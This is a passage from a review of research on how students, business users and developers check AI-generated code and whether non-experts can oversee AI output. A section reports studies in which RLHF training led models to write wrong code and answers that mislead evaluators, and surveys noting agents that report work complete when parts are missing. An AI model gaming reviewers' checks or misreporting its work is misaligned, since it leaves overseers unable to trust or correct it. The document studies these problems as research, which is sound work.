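| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
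| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, much like the students in Hamburg who kept asking for another fix.

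As with the different ways of accepting edits, people chose how to use the assistant, so better or more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The 86% comes from only two people. Anthropic also notes in its summary that these patterns don't establish cause and effect. Explanations were associated with high scores here but low scores in Balepur and colleagues' study, which is another reason not to assume that asking for explanations is enough.

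Copying code by hand doesn't seem to be enough either. In one comparison, people who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it but did no better on the quiz. Any benefit from effort probably comes from working something out rather than from typing.

Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last or whether the AI group would catch up with more practice. The experiment also tested a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because they leave people with less to do. With the chat assistant, even writing a question made some participants reread the instructions and think about what they needed to know.

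## Tools and teaching meant to improve the decision

Most remedies for the errors described so far are meant to help students read code better, make it easier to check, or make them pause before accepting it. A remedy may change which code students keep, help them do better later without AI, or only improve their opinion of the tool. Studies have mostly measured the last two effects.

### Working through the code before using it

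Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues designed seven techniques that make students engage with generated code before they can use it (*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, 2024).

| Technique | What the student has to do |
|---|---|
| Guided write-over | Type over each line while reading explanations of its parts |
| Code puzzle | Put scrambled lines in the right order and indent them |
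| Verify and review | Find and fix three or four planted errors, with hints available |
| Interactive pseudocode | Write the code from a plan in ordinary language, without seeing the solution |
| Explain before usage | Answer three to five questions about parts of the code |
| Lead and reveal | Choose what the program should do next, which reveals the matching line |
| Trace and predict | Step through the code on a sample input and predict the values of variables |

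For the function that counts negative numbers, a student using lead and reveal might have to choose what the program needs before it goes through the list. Choosing "a counter set to zero" would reveal `count = 0`. A student using trace and predict would see the whole function and, at a pause inside the loop, predict the value of `count`.

The first experiment involved 82 students in a university data structures course. Each student worked on four tasks with either one of the techniques or ordinary generated code and an explanation, then wrote two similar programs without AI. The group that had used ordinary generated code scored 31.5% on average, compared with 58.3% for the lead-and-reveal group and 54.1% for each of the code-puzzle and trace-and-predict groups. These gaps are big, but each group had only 10 or 11 students, whose scores varied widely, and none was statistically significant.

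The techniques also took time. Students averaged about 10 minutes with ordinary generated code, 15 with lead and reveal, and over 17 with the code puzzle and guided write-over. One student called the write-over "extremely annoying". Frustration was most notable among students who had to find planted errors, at 73 on a 100-point scale compared with 47 for ordinary code, though the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for multiple comparisons. Six of the 11 said the errors confused them. Others said the hints turned into corrections, so they didn't have to think.

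In the second experiment, 42 students used ordinary generated code and improved versions of two techniques, lead-and-reveal and trace-and-predict. Lead-and-reveal now required written answers instead of multiple choice, and trace-and-predict also asked students to explain the code. Afterwards, students filled in missing lines in similar programs.

| | Average time with the code | Average score afterwards, without AI |
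|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated code | 8 minutes | 57.6% |
| Lead and reveal | 14 minutes | 55.0% |
| Trace and predict | 21 minutes | 64.3% |

The differences in scores were again not significant, and lead and reveal had gone from first place to last. Kazemitabaar and colleagues still recommend lead and reveal because students' confidence matched their later scores better after using it (a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.16 for ordinary code and 0.15 for trace and predict). This is weak evidence. The reported significance levels fit 84 data points, which suggests the researchers counted each student's two test tasks separately. With one data point per student, a correlation of 0.26 would not be significant. The gap between 0.26 and 0.16 could also easily be chance.

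Neither experiment shows whether the techniques help students reject wrong code, because all the generated code was correct apart from the planted errors. The techniques might discourage checking. In the first experiment, students ran ordinary generated code 3.9 times on average, but 0.6 times after tracing it and 0.3 times after writing it from pseudocode. This makes sense because they had often seen or tested the code by then, but running it less would matter if the assistant's solution had a fault that the exercise didn't cover.

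### Comments and marks on doubtful lines

Comments and explanations take less of a student's time. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI solutions to a JavaScript problem, with or without AI-written comments, and measured how closely each submission resembled the AI's solution. Comments significantly affected how programmers used the AI's code, regardless of their expertise, but similarity doesn't show whether the code they used was good.

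A comment can also be wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. It also cites a finding that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

A code editor could instead mark the parts of the code that most need checking. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to mark, in a study where 30 programmers worked with faulty Codex solutions. A language model produces code in small pieces called tokens and gives each a probability. The first method marked the tokens with the lowest probability, and the second marked those that programmers were most likely to change.

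The two methods can mark very different parts of the code. In one of the study's examples, the code contained `1` where it needed `-1`. The first method marked the function's name, because the model could have chosen many reasonable names, while the second marked the incorrect `1`.

Marking code based on the model's probabilities gave no benefit over leaving it unmarked, but marking the parts programmers were likely to edit led to faster work and more targeted changes. The researchers predicted those edits from the changes nine other programmers made when asked to correct the same solutions. The experiment therefore shows that good marks can help, but not that a code editor can produce them for new code. Every solution contained errors, so the experiment also couldn't test whether marks lead people to change correct code.

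*HiLDe* (2025) cites the failure of the probability-based marks as a reason to give programmers more than marks, and describes a tool that also shows alternatives to each marked token. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on judging tutors' praise, highlighting did not notably change how often people followed wrong verdicts.

### Practice in reviewing solutions

Courses can also make students practice judging AI work. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) compared this with ordinary problem-solving among 220 students in a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University. Each of six homework assignments had one especially hard problem. Half the class solved it, which usually meant designing an algorithm and proving it worked. The other half gave the problem to ChatGPT and explained what was wrong with its answer. The groups swapped roles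 halfway through the course.

Students got higher homework marks when they evaluated answers instead of solving problems, but the groups did equally well on the midterm, the final exam and exam problems closely related to the homework. The final exam couldn't have shown much difference, because by then each group had done three assignments of each kind. The midterm is a fairer comparison, but the hard problem was worth only 10 of the 100 points on each assignment. The study suggests that a little reviewing can replace a little problem-solving without harm. It doesn't show whether students became better reviewers. The researchers deliberately chose problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong, so a student could learn to expect a flaw every time.

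Teachers can also ask students to explain the code they submit. In the first course described in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, students could use AI freely but had a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant after each weekly assignment. The interviewer asked how the program worked and why the student had written it that way, then watched them run it on set cases. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment grade, which gave students a good reason to understand any code they pasted in.

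Exam scores did not differ significantly from those of earlier years, when the course had banned AI, even though students now pasted in more of their code. Students also liked the interviews. These results are encouraging, but the course had also moved its lectures to videos that students watched before class, so the steady scores can't be credited to the interviews alone. Nobody tested whether students rejected more faulty code. Interviewing 96 students also takes 24 hours a week, not counting scheduling and training.

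### Seeing values while the code runs

Making code easier to check may lead more students to check it. In the 2023 experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues, eight of the 17 programmers used live programming, in which the editor displays the values of variables beside the code and updates them as the programmer types. The other nine had to run the code themselves and add commands to print any values they wanted to see.

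One task, mentioned earlier, was to find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a string and break ties alphabetically. None of the five suggestions that participants received was fully correct. The following function has the same kind of fault as one of them:

```python
def dominant_pair(text):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i + 2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
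    best = text[:2]
    for pair in counts:
        if counts[pair] >= counts[best]:
            best = pair
    return best
```

The first loop counts each pair, and the second looks for the highest count. In the string "agctctag", both "ag" and "ct" appear twice, so the function should return "ag". It returns "ct" because `>=` lets a later pair replace an earlier one with the same count.

A programmer who only runs the function sees "ct", which looks reasonable. The live display also shows a count of 2 beside both "ag" and "ct", so the tie is much easier to notice.

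The programmer still has to know how to fix the code. Changing `>=` to `>` gives the right answer for this string, but only because "ag" appears first. The changed function would return "ct" again on "ctagagct". In the paper's example, based partly on one participant's session, the programmer collects the tied pairs in a list and tries several versions of Python's sorting command until the display shows the right result.

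Without the live display, three people submitted a wrong program for this task and believed it was right. On the other task, which involved calculating statistics from a table, three ran out of time while still judging the suggestions. Nobody with the display did either. The researchers count the first as over-reliance and the second as under-reliance.

Neither difference was significant (p = 0.206 for each task). If the display had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. For the usual test to show a significant difference in groups this small, five of the nine people without the display would have had to fail, and none of those with it. The same person accounted for one failure of each kind.

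Five of the eight people with the live display noticed the tie by looking at intermediate values, compared with one person without the display. On the table task, people with the display spent a median of 14% of their time reading suggestions, compared with 30% for those without it, and reported less mental effort. The display seems to have changed how people checked code, but the study is too small to show that they made better decisions, and it didn't measure later learning.

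### Writing the tests first

A live display can reveal a fault only if the input triggers it. The function above would have looked correct with a string that had no tie. If students write tests before they see any code, they have to think about awkward inputs without being influenced by the assistant's solution.

With some tools, the programmer and the AI share this work. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, which uses tests to clarify what the programmer wants and narrow down the code suggestions. For the function that counts negatives, a tool like this might ask whether the list 4, 0, −2, −9 should give 2. A "yes" would rule out any suggestion that counts zero. People using TiCoder reported significantly less mental load while judging code.

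It matters who writes the tests. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), some students felt less accountable for tests that ChatGPT had written and were more inclined to accept them uncritically. Students also complained that these tests missed unusual cases. An assistant that fails to handle zero in a function may also leave zero out of the tests, and a student would then see faulty code pass all of them.

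*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared TestCompass with general-purpose AI in a study of 18 novices. TestCompass recommends what to test but leaves students to write the tests. Students with general-purpose AI wrote more tests, generally covered more of the code and found their tools more helpful, but most differences in test quality were not significant. Neither approach consistently improved students' confidence or how much they thought they knew.

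None of these studies measured whether students keep fewer faults in an assistant's code when they write their own tests before seeing it. Writing tests first is a sensible habit, but these studies can't show that it improves the decision.

### Making students pause

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes someone think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and having to consider another diagnosis. A 2021 experiment described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) tested such steps with 199 people. The steps reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it, while explanations didn't reduce it. The steps also made the system less pleasant to use and helped some people more than others.

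In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) applied the idea to generated code. The 78 participants were undergraduates and recent graduates of short coding courses who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a course-enrollment app. A third worked without AI, a third used it freely, and a third had to pass an "Explanation Gate" before adding AI-generated code.

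The gate kept the code locked until students could explain how it worked and how it updated the app's data. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and students needed at least a 3 to unlock the code. "I added a button so that when you click it the course is added" would score 1, because it describes only what the user sees. A score of 3 required explaining cause and effect, for example that the app waits for the database to confirm before it updates the course list. After a low score, the model provided guiding questions.

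The researcher then switched off the AI and introduced a bug in the enrollment code. The app no longer waited for the database, so a newly added course could disappear when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | Average time to build the app | App's score on 12 checks | Repaired the later fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes | 65.2% | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 minutes | 92.4% | 6 of 26 |
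| AI with the gate | 65 minutes | 89.1% | 16 of 26 |

Among people who used AI, the gate raised the repair rate from 23% to 62%. Each group was small, so the real improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 63 percentage points. This is still the strongest result for any of these remedies on work done later without AI.

The test may also overstate the gate's benefit. The gate's standard question was about how the code updated the app's data, and the fault was planted in that same part of the program, so the gate had already directed students' attention there. A fault elsewhere, such as in the search function, might have produced a smaller gap. People who had to pass the gate also spent more time on the code, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have helped.

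The difference in tests could explain why this result looks so much better than Kazemitabaar and colleagues' results for similar techniques. Students repairing the app needed to remember a program they had just built, while those in the earlier experiments had to write new code, which is a harder test of learning.

The experiment doesn't show whether the gate improved decisions about wrong code. A student can explain well how a function works and still miss that it does the wrong thing. For example, "it adds one whenever a number is zero or less" accurately describes the faulty counting function, and a judge that scores only understanding might accept that explanation. It would be better to ask students to predict the function's output for a list containing zero and compare it with what the exercise requires.

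Students needed 2.4 attempts on average to get through the gate, and 72% initially called it annoying or an obstacle. Most of the rejected answers just repeated the prompt or variable names. But 64% of the students who had the gate and repaired the fault said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look.

Students may avoid such steps if they can. *TutorTrace* (2026) cites a course assistant that let students switch off its restrictions and see a solution. Half of the 885 students did so on at least one of the three problems, and 14% did so on all three. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that when steps are compulsory, experienced reviewers may learn to fill them with meaningless text, and that a forced pause under an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases.

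### Planted faults and journals as lessons

The Auckland exercise with planted faults gave students practice in reading code someone else had written, interpreting a failed test and making a small repair. Nearly all solved at least two of the five problems, the number they needed for credit. Afterwards, about 52% agreed that it was easy to find and fix the bugs, and 64% said they understood their own code better than AI code. Students often described the exercise as useful practice in understanding and debugging code.

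These are students' opinions, and students can enjoy an exercise without learning much from it. Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group, didn't test students before and after the exercise, and didn't check whether they were better at finding faults weeks later. They propose experiments that would fill these gaps.

The exercise also gave students little practice in recognizing good code. Only about 7% of the assistant's replies contained a correct program, so a student who assumed that every program was wrong would nearly always have been right. The same assumption would mislead them when using an assistant that is usually correct. One student, after being reminded that the faults were deliberate, suggested that AI models in general may give wrong answers so that people send more prompts.

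Mahmoud argues that students need repeated practice with output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, unsuitable for its context, or right for the wrong reason. They also need independent ways to tell these apart, such as tests and documentation. A teacher could plant faults in only some programs and ask students to judge whether each one is correct before they see any test results.

Reflective journals like those in the Sydney study give students practice in stating what is wrong with an answer, how sure they are and what they did about it. The study had no comparison group without journals, so it can't show whether keeping one improves people's judgment. Pădurean and colleagues cite research in which reflection improved how people monitored their work but made the work slower and less satisfying, and they suggest keeping longer reflections optional.

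A journal would teach more if students later found out whether they had been right. Pitts and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which students predict how much they will rely on an AI and then compare the prediction with what they did. Their pilot didn't test this exercise.

### When caution costs good code

Warnings and forced pauses might reduce over-reliance only by making students suspicious of everything. Student A from the earlier example shows how harmful this could be. Suppose A receives 100 pieces of code, 5 of them faulty. A warning might lower A's threshold to the neutral point without making A better at reading code. Good training might instead double A's sensitivity and leave A's bias unchanged.

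| | Faults caught, out of 5 | Good pieces rejected, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Student A at first | 1.7 | 12 |
| After the warning | 3.2 | 34 |
| After the training | 2.4 | 6 |

The warning leads to more caught faults than the training does, but A also rejects 22 more good pieces of code than before. A study that counted only caught faults would rank the warning first and leave out those extra rejections.

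Most of the experiments above couldn't have detected whether an intervention made people reject correct code. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people only faulty code, Dickey and colleagues chose problems that ChatGPT got wrong, and participants who tried the seven engagement techniques didn't have to decide whether to keep the code. Ferdowsi and colleagues tried to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, but their measure of under-reliance actually measured time. Chen and colleagues measured both properly, though for judgements about praise rather than code, so they could see that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong verdicts.

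There is some indirect evidence that the Explanation Gate didn't make students throw away a lot of good code. If it had, their apps should have been clearly worse, but they scored only about three points lower than those of students with unrestricted AI, a difference that could be chance. However, students had plenty of time and could keep trying until they passed. Someone with a deadline in ten minutes might give up on a correct function they couldn't explain.

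Friction seemed to reduce reliance in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), where people wrote answers based on a document. Those who had to write their own answer first used less of the AI's text, but this didn't prevent the harm from wrong AI text. The study recommends adding friction only when the AI isn't highly confident. That would avoid many needless interruptions, but it wouldn't help with faults the AI is confident about. A model's uncertainty can also be about something harmless, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' example with the function's name.

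Giving people evidence they can check may work better than a general warning. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which links to sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. A test that includes a zero could do the same for the counting function by giving a student a reason to reject the version with `<=` and keep the one with `<`.

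## What this implies for non-experts who oversee AI output

Rules on AI increasingly require people to oversee it. As Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), such rules assume that people can do this, without looking closely at how. The research on students gives reason to doubt the assumption:

1. Having a person check AI output makes it safe only if that person can tell bad output from good and act on the difference.
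2. Novices often can't.
3. Many people who check AI output know no more about the work in front of them than novices know about programming.
4. So putting a person in the loop doesn't by itself make the output safe.

Checking by non-experts can still be useful. Student A from the earlier example rejected a third of the flawed code, which is better than rejecting none if A's needless deletions do little harm. The argument holds even if some novices review well, because the mistake is counting a reviewer as a safeguard without finding out what the reviewer can catch.

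The power to act matters as well as the ability to judge. A student who knows that code is wrong can always delete it, but an employee who has no say over a release may spot a fault and be unable to get it fixed.

### When nobody reads the output

A person may not need to judge the output at all if a computer can. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had made it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so someone reading a line a second would need more than six months without a break. But it is in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

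They gave four reasons. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the proof without errors and obtained the same file. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports separate checks, in which one independent checker checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

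Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the bugs people found in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at looking for them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, since two are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote one with a formal proof of its correctness. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a checker's bug without being told to.

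No checker can confirm that the statement in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to judge that. In this case, qualified people had already done so. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before anyone had a proof of it.

Alpöge's release also proved results about a related family of functions, using its own statements of those results. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes points that would make the statement false. Choosing wrongly between "less than" and "less than or equal to" also breaks the function for counting negative numbers, but in these two statements a person needs to know number theory to choose correctly.

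The argument's opening claim therefore needs changing, because an overseer doesn't have to be able to judge the output if someone competent has specified a check for it. When this works, it saves a great deal of effort, since experts can examine about twenty lines once on behalf of everyone who relies on the other 17 million lines. Students benefit in the same way, on a smaller scale, when a teacher writes good hidden tests.

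Most AI output comes with no such specification. For a small program, writing one can take as much understanding as writing the code. "Return how many numbers are below zero" is nearly as long as the function itself, and a novice who forgets about zero in the code may also forget about it in the specification. For many questions people ask an AI at work, such as why sales rose one week and not another, nobody could write down in advance the conditions a correct answer must satisfy.

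### Business users judging data analyses

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had degrees and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had professional experience of programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. An AI model, Llama 3.1, had written and run the code. Participants saw only a plain-language description of the methods and results, which the researchers had corrected where it didn't match the code.

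The researchers tried hard to make people careful. Every task carried a note that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

Even so, participants didn't consistently catch any of the flaws. Many were noticed by only one person, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000, which five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed that, although seeing the problem takes marketing knowledge rather than statistics.

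In a second survey, with 18 new participants and new analyses, the researchers tried to make flaws easier to see. When they broke each description into labeled steps, eight of nine people noticed the problem with the price range. When they also listed two alternatives to each step, only four of nine did. On four other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help, even though they had little to do with the flaws people found. With nine people in each comparison, these differences are weak evidence for either format.

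Like several of the student experiments, the study can't show how often people would have rejected sound work, because every analysis contained at least one flaw. Some of the flaws are also debatable. The researchers faulted the AI for considering only levels of spending and promotion that the company had tried before, but it had been told to stay "within reasonable ranges". Someone may also distrust an analysis without being able to list its flaws, and that distrust could be enough to stop them from acting on it.

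Still, these participants had more warning and more reason to look for errors than most people have at work. They had marketing experience, yet they missed marketing mistakes. The researchers think people struggle to apply what they know to an unfamiliar technical method. Participants did find some flaws that involved data science, despite their lack of training. One chief marketing officer objected that an analysis had no data or illustration to support it, a reasonable complaint from someone who can't judge the method.

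### Researchers who write code

The researchers whose accounts O'Brien and colleagues analyzed know more about programming than the business users do. Half had at least six years' experience, although about 40% were student research assistants. They mostly checked AI-generated code by running it, and only 2% of the accounts mentioned a review by another person.

Running code is a reasonable check if the person knows what the result should be. One researcher made two small data files for which the answer was easy to work out, and ran the generated code on those. Many non-experts could do the same, because it takes knowledge of the data but little ability to read code. But in 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check the researcher mentioned. A graph can look right even when it leaves out half the data, yet several people thought they could more or less validate plotting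 code by looking at the graph, and one said they would probably accept such code immediately.

O'Brien and colleagues found that people with more programming experience didn't report more checks, or different ones. But those with less than about four years' experience tended to rate the AI's ability to do the task above their own, while those with more tended to rate their own ability higher. People were also surer of their judgement of the output if they had more confidence in the AI (a correlation of 0.33) or in themselves (0.30), but how sure they were wasn't reliably related to the checks they reported. A manager who asks whether someone is confident about a piece of AI-generated code may therefore learn more about that person's opinion of the AI than about the code.

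Nobody examined the code, so these accounts can't show how many faults the researchers missed. People may also have done checks they didn't think worth mentioning.

### Experienced developers

Interviews with professional developers suggest how much experience would help. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. These developers began overseeing the agent before it wrote any code, by restricting what it could touch, drafting plans with it, and splitting large jobs into pieces small enough to test. They found reviewing the code harder, because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it.

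They took shortcuts by assuming that an agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

That developer had read every line and thought it looked legitimate. Someone can be an expert in one programming language and close to a novice in another, and AI assistants make it easy to switch between them. So the claim that many overseers know no more than novices is best understood as a claim about particular tasks. None of these studies shows what share of AI output goes to people who can't judge it, but job titles and years of experience are unlikely to reveal that share.

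Experience seems to make people read AI-generated code more carefully, at least by their own account. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* includes a survey of 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors. Thorough readers made up about 11% of those with up to seven years' experience and 51% of those with eight or more. All but one of the 116 had accepted code that they later found had a subtle bug. Most programmers could say the same about code from colleagues, so it is more worrying that 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't afterwards explain.

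Reading the code doesn't show everything an agent does. An agent may also run commands, open private files or connect to other services without leaving a trace in the program. Agents often ask permission for such actions first. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

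Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Those who were aware of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without careful review (70%, compared with 43%). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a quick look is enough for a harmless command, and the survey measured developers' habits without recording whether they led to mistakes.

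The volume of code is part of the problem. In the same survey, 69% agreed that reviewing code line by line can't keep up with what agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Students reading a six-line function rarely have too much code to review, but they still have trouble spotting problems in plausible code.

### Where students are a poor stand-in

Students differ from people at work in ways that make them look both worse and better at oversight than they would otherwise be.

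Students who keep wrong code lose marks at most, and usually find out within minutes. They have less reason to check than someone whose decision could cost a company money, so they may look more careless. Students also know little beyond what the course has taught them, whereas a biologist who can't follow a program can still see that a cell count is impossible, and may be able to ask a colleague. Most of the experiments on students didn't let them ask anyone for help.

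On the other hand, exercises are short, with clear instructions and known answers, and a marking system catches many of the faults that students miss. The business users had none of this. If the AI gave poor advice on pricing, the company might never find out that another price would have sold more, and without that feedback people can't get better at spotting such errors.

Students and non-expert overseers also have different purposes. Students sometimes delete correct code for practice, but a manager who wants an answer has no reason to do this. The students are also taking a course that should make them better judges, while someone who uses AI to avoid learning statistics may know no more statistics in five years.

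The exact error rates from student experiments therefore shouldn't be applied to other people, but the causes of the errors probably do carry over. Business users, like students, had trouble following the method, and developers, like students, took a passing test as proof. Either problem can occur in any field where the output looks finished and checking it takes skill.

### Output that wins approval

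Training can also make an AI's mistakes harder to see. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that would be rated highly. If raters can't see a kind of error, the training doesn't discourage it and may even reward it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on hard programming problems. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had judged programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests.

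Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs from before and after the training, with ten minutes for each and the option of running them. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs from before the training and 47.9% of those from after it. The model had barely improved at solving the problems, but its wrong programs had become harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the increase.

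In a second task, 35 people judged a model's answers to questions about long stories. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by a similar amount, from 41.0% to 65.1% with one method of rating answers during training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code behind these results (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training program had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The system that rated the answers never saw the story, so in those cases the model could improve only by sounding persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for one of the rating methods and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared.

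They didn't repeat the programming experiment or the tests with human evaluators, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, and that a tight length limit may have led the model to write dense code that is hard to read. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the experiment exaggerates how large it is.

In a related finding, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, while four kinds of misleading language became more common. These results don't show whether readers could recognize the misleading language.

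The 2024 figures are therefore poor estimates of how much today's training misleads people. It is still plausible that training teaches models to mislead reviewers, and this would matter most for reviewers whose checks are easy to predict. If a model learns to write code that passes two simple inputs, a novice who tries only two simple inputs will miss its errors. Faulty code is less likely to handle an unusual input or pass a test written by someone else.

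### Better models and AI reviewers

None of this may matter if AI models are nearly always right. The best ones already solve almost every beginner's exercise, and people who rely on them for those exercises will seldom go wrong. In that case, the output is safe because the model is accurate, and the reviewer adds little. As in the earlier calculation with 100 pieces of code, a mediocre reviewer of a very accurate assistant can even do more harm than good, unless missing a fault is much worse than deleting code needlessly.

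Errors in larger jobs also don't seem to be rare yet. In late summer 2026, 41% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often saw agents report work as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often saw output that was plausible but incorrect.

Greater accuracy may also lead people to produce more code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. If "a few hundred" means 400, even 10,000 lines is 25 times as much code, and faults per line would have to fall by 96% to keep the total number of faults the same.

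Another reply is that AI can do the checking. Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a system that handled tasks such as scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. She couldn't have written the code herself, and she couldn't realistically control it by reading it. One agent wrote the code, and others reviewed it without seeing the first agent's conversation. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies.

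The checks found real problems, but they also failed in ways that were hard to notice. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if two of ten checks never ran and the other eight passed, it would show 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor classified a long but legitimate job as failed and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the system.

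The agents that reviewed changes before release were Claude models, like the one that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots. Students who ask a second chatbot to check the first one's code run the same risk.

The operator found ways to test her checks without reading code. She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To see whether a test could catch a certain failure, she had that failure deliberately recreated and confirmed that the test failed. She also tried new features on a private copy of the system, kept the agents away from real data, and let nothing go live without her approval. A non-expert can do all of this if they know which failures to worry about.

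That is a large proviso, and a single case can't show that the system was safe or had fewer faults than it would have had otherwise. Ferris and Bonilla note that her approach worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved correctly. It worked worst for hidden properties like backups, where she relied on software to check whether other software was working.

AI was more useful as a checker for the Riemann proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent from the same company whose AI had helped write the proof. This was acceptable because the agent only ran proof checkers, and anyone who doubted the result could run them again. Similarly, on a smaller scale, when an AI reviewer reports an input that makes code fail, a novice can check by running the code on that input.

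### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The article doesn't cover most coding assistants. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, ignore or override the output, and stop the system.

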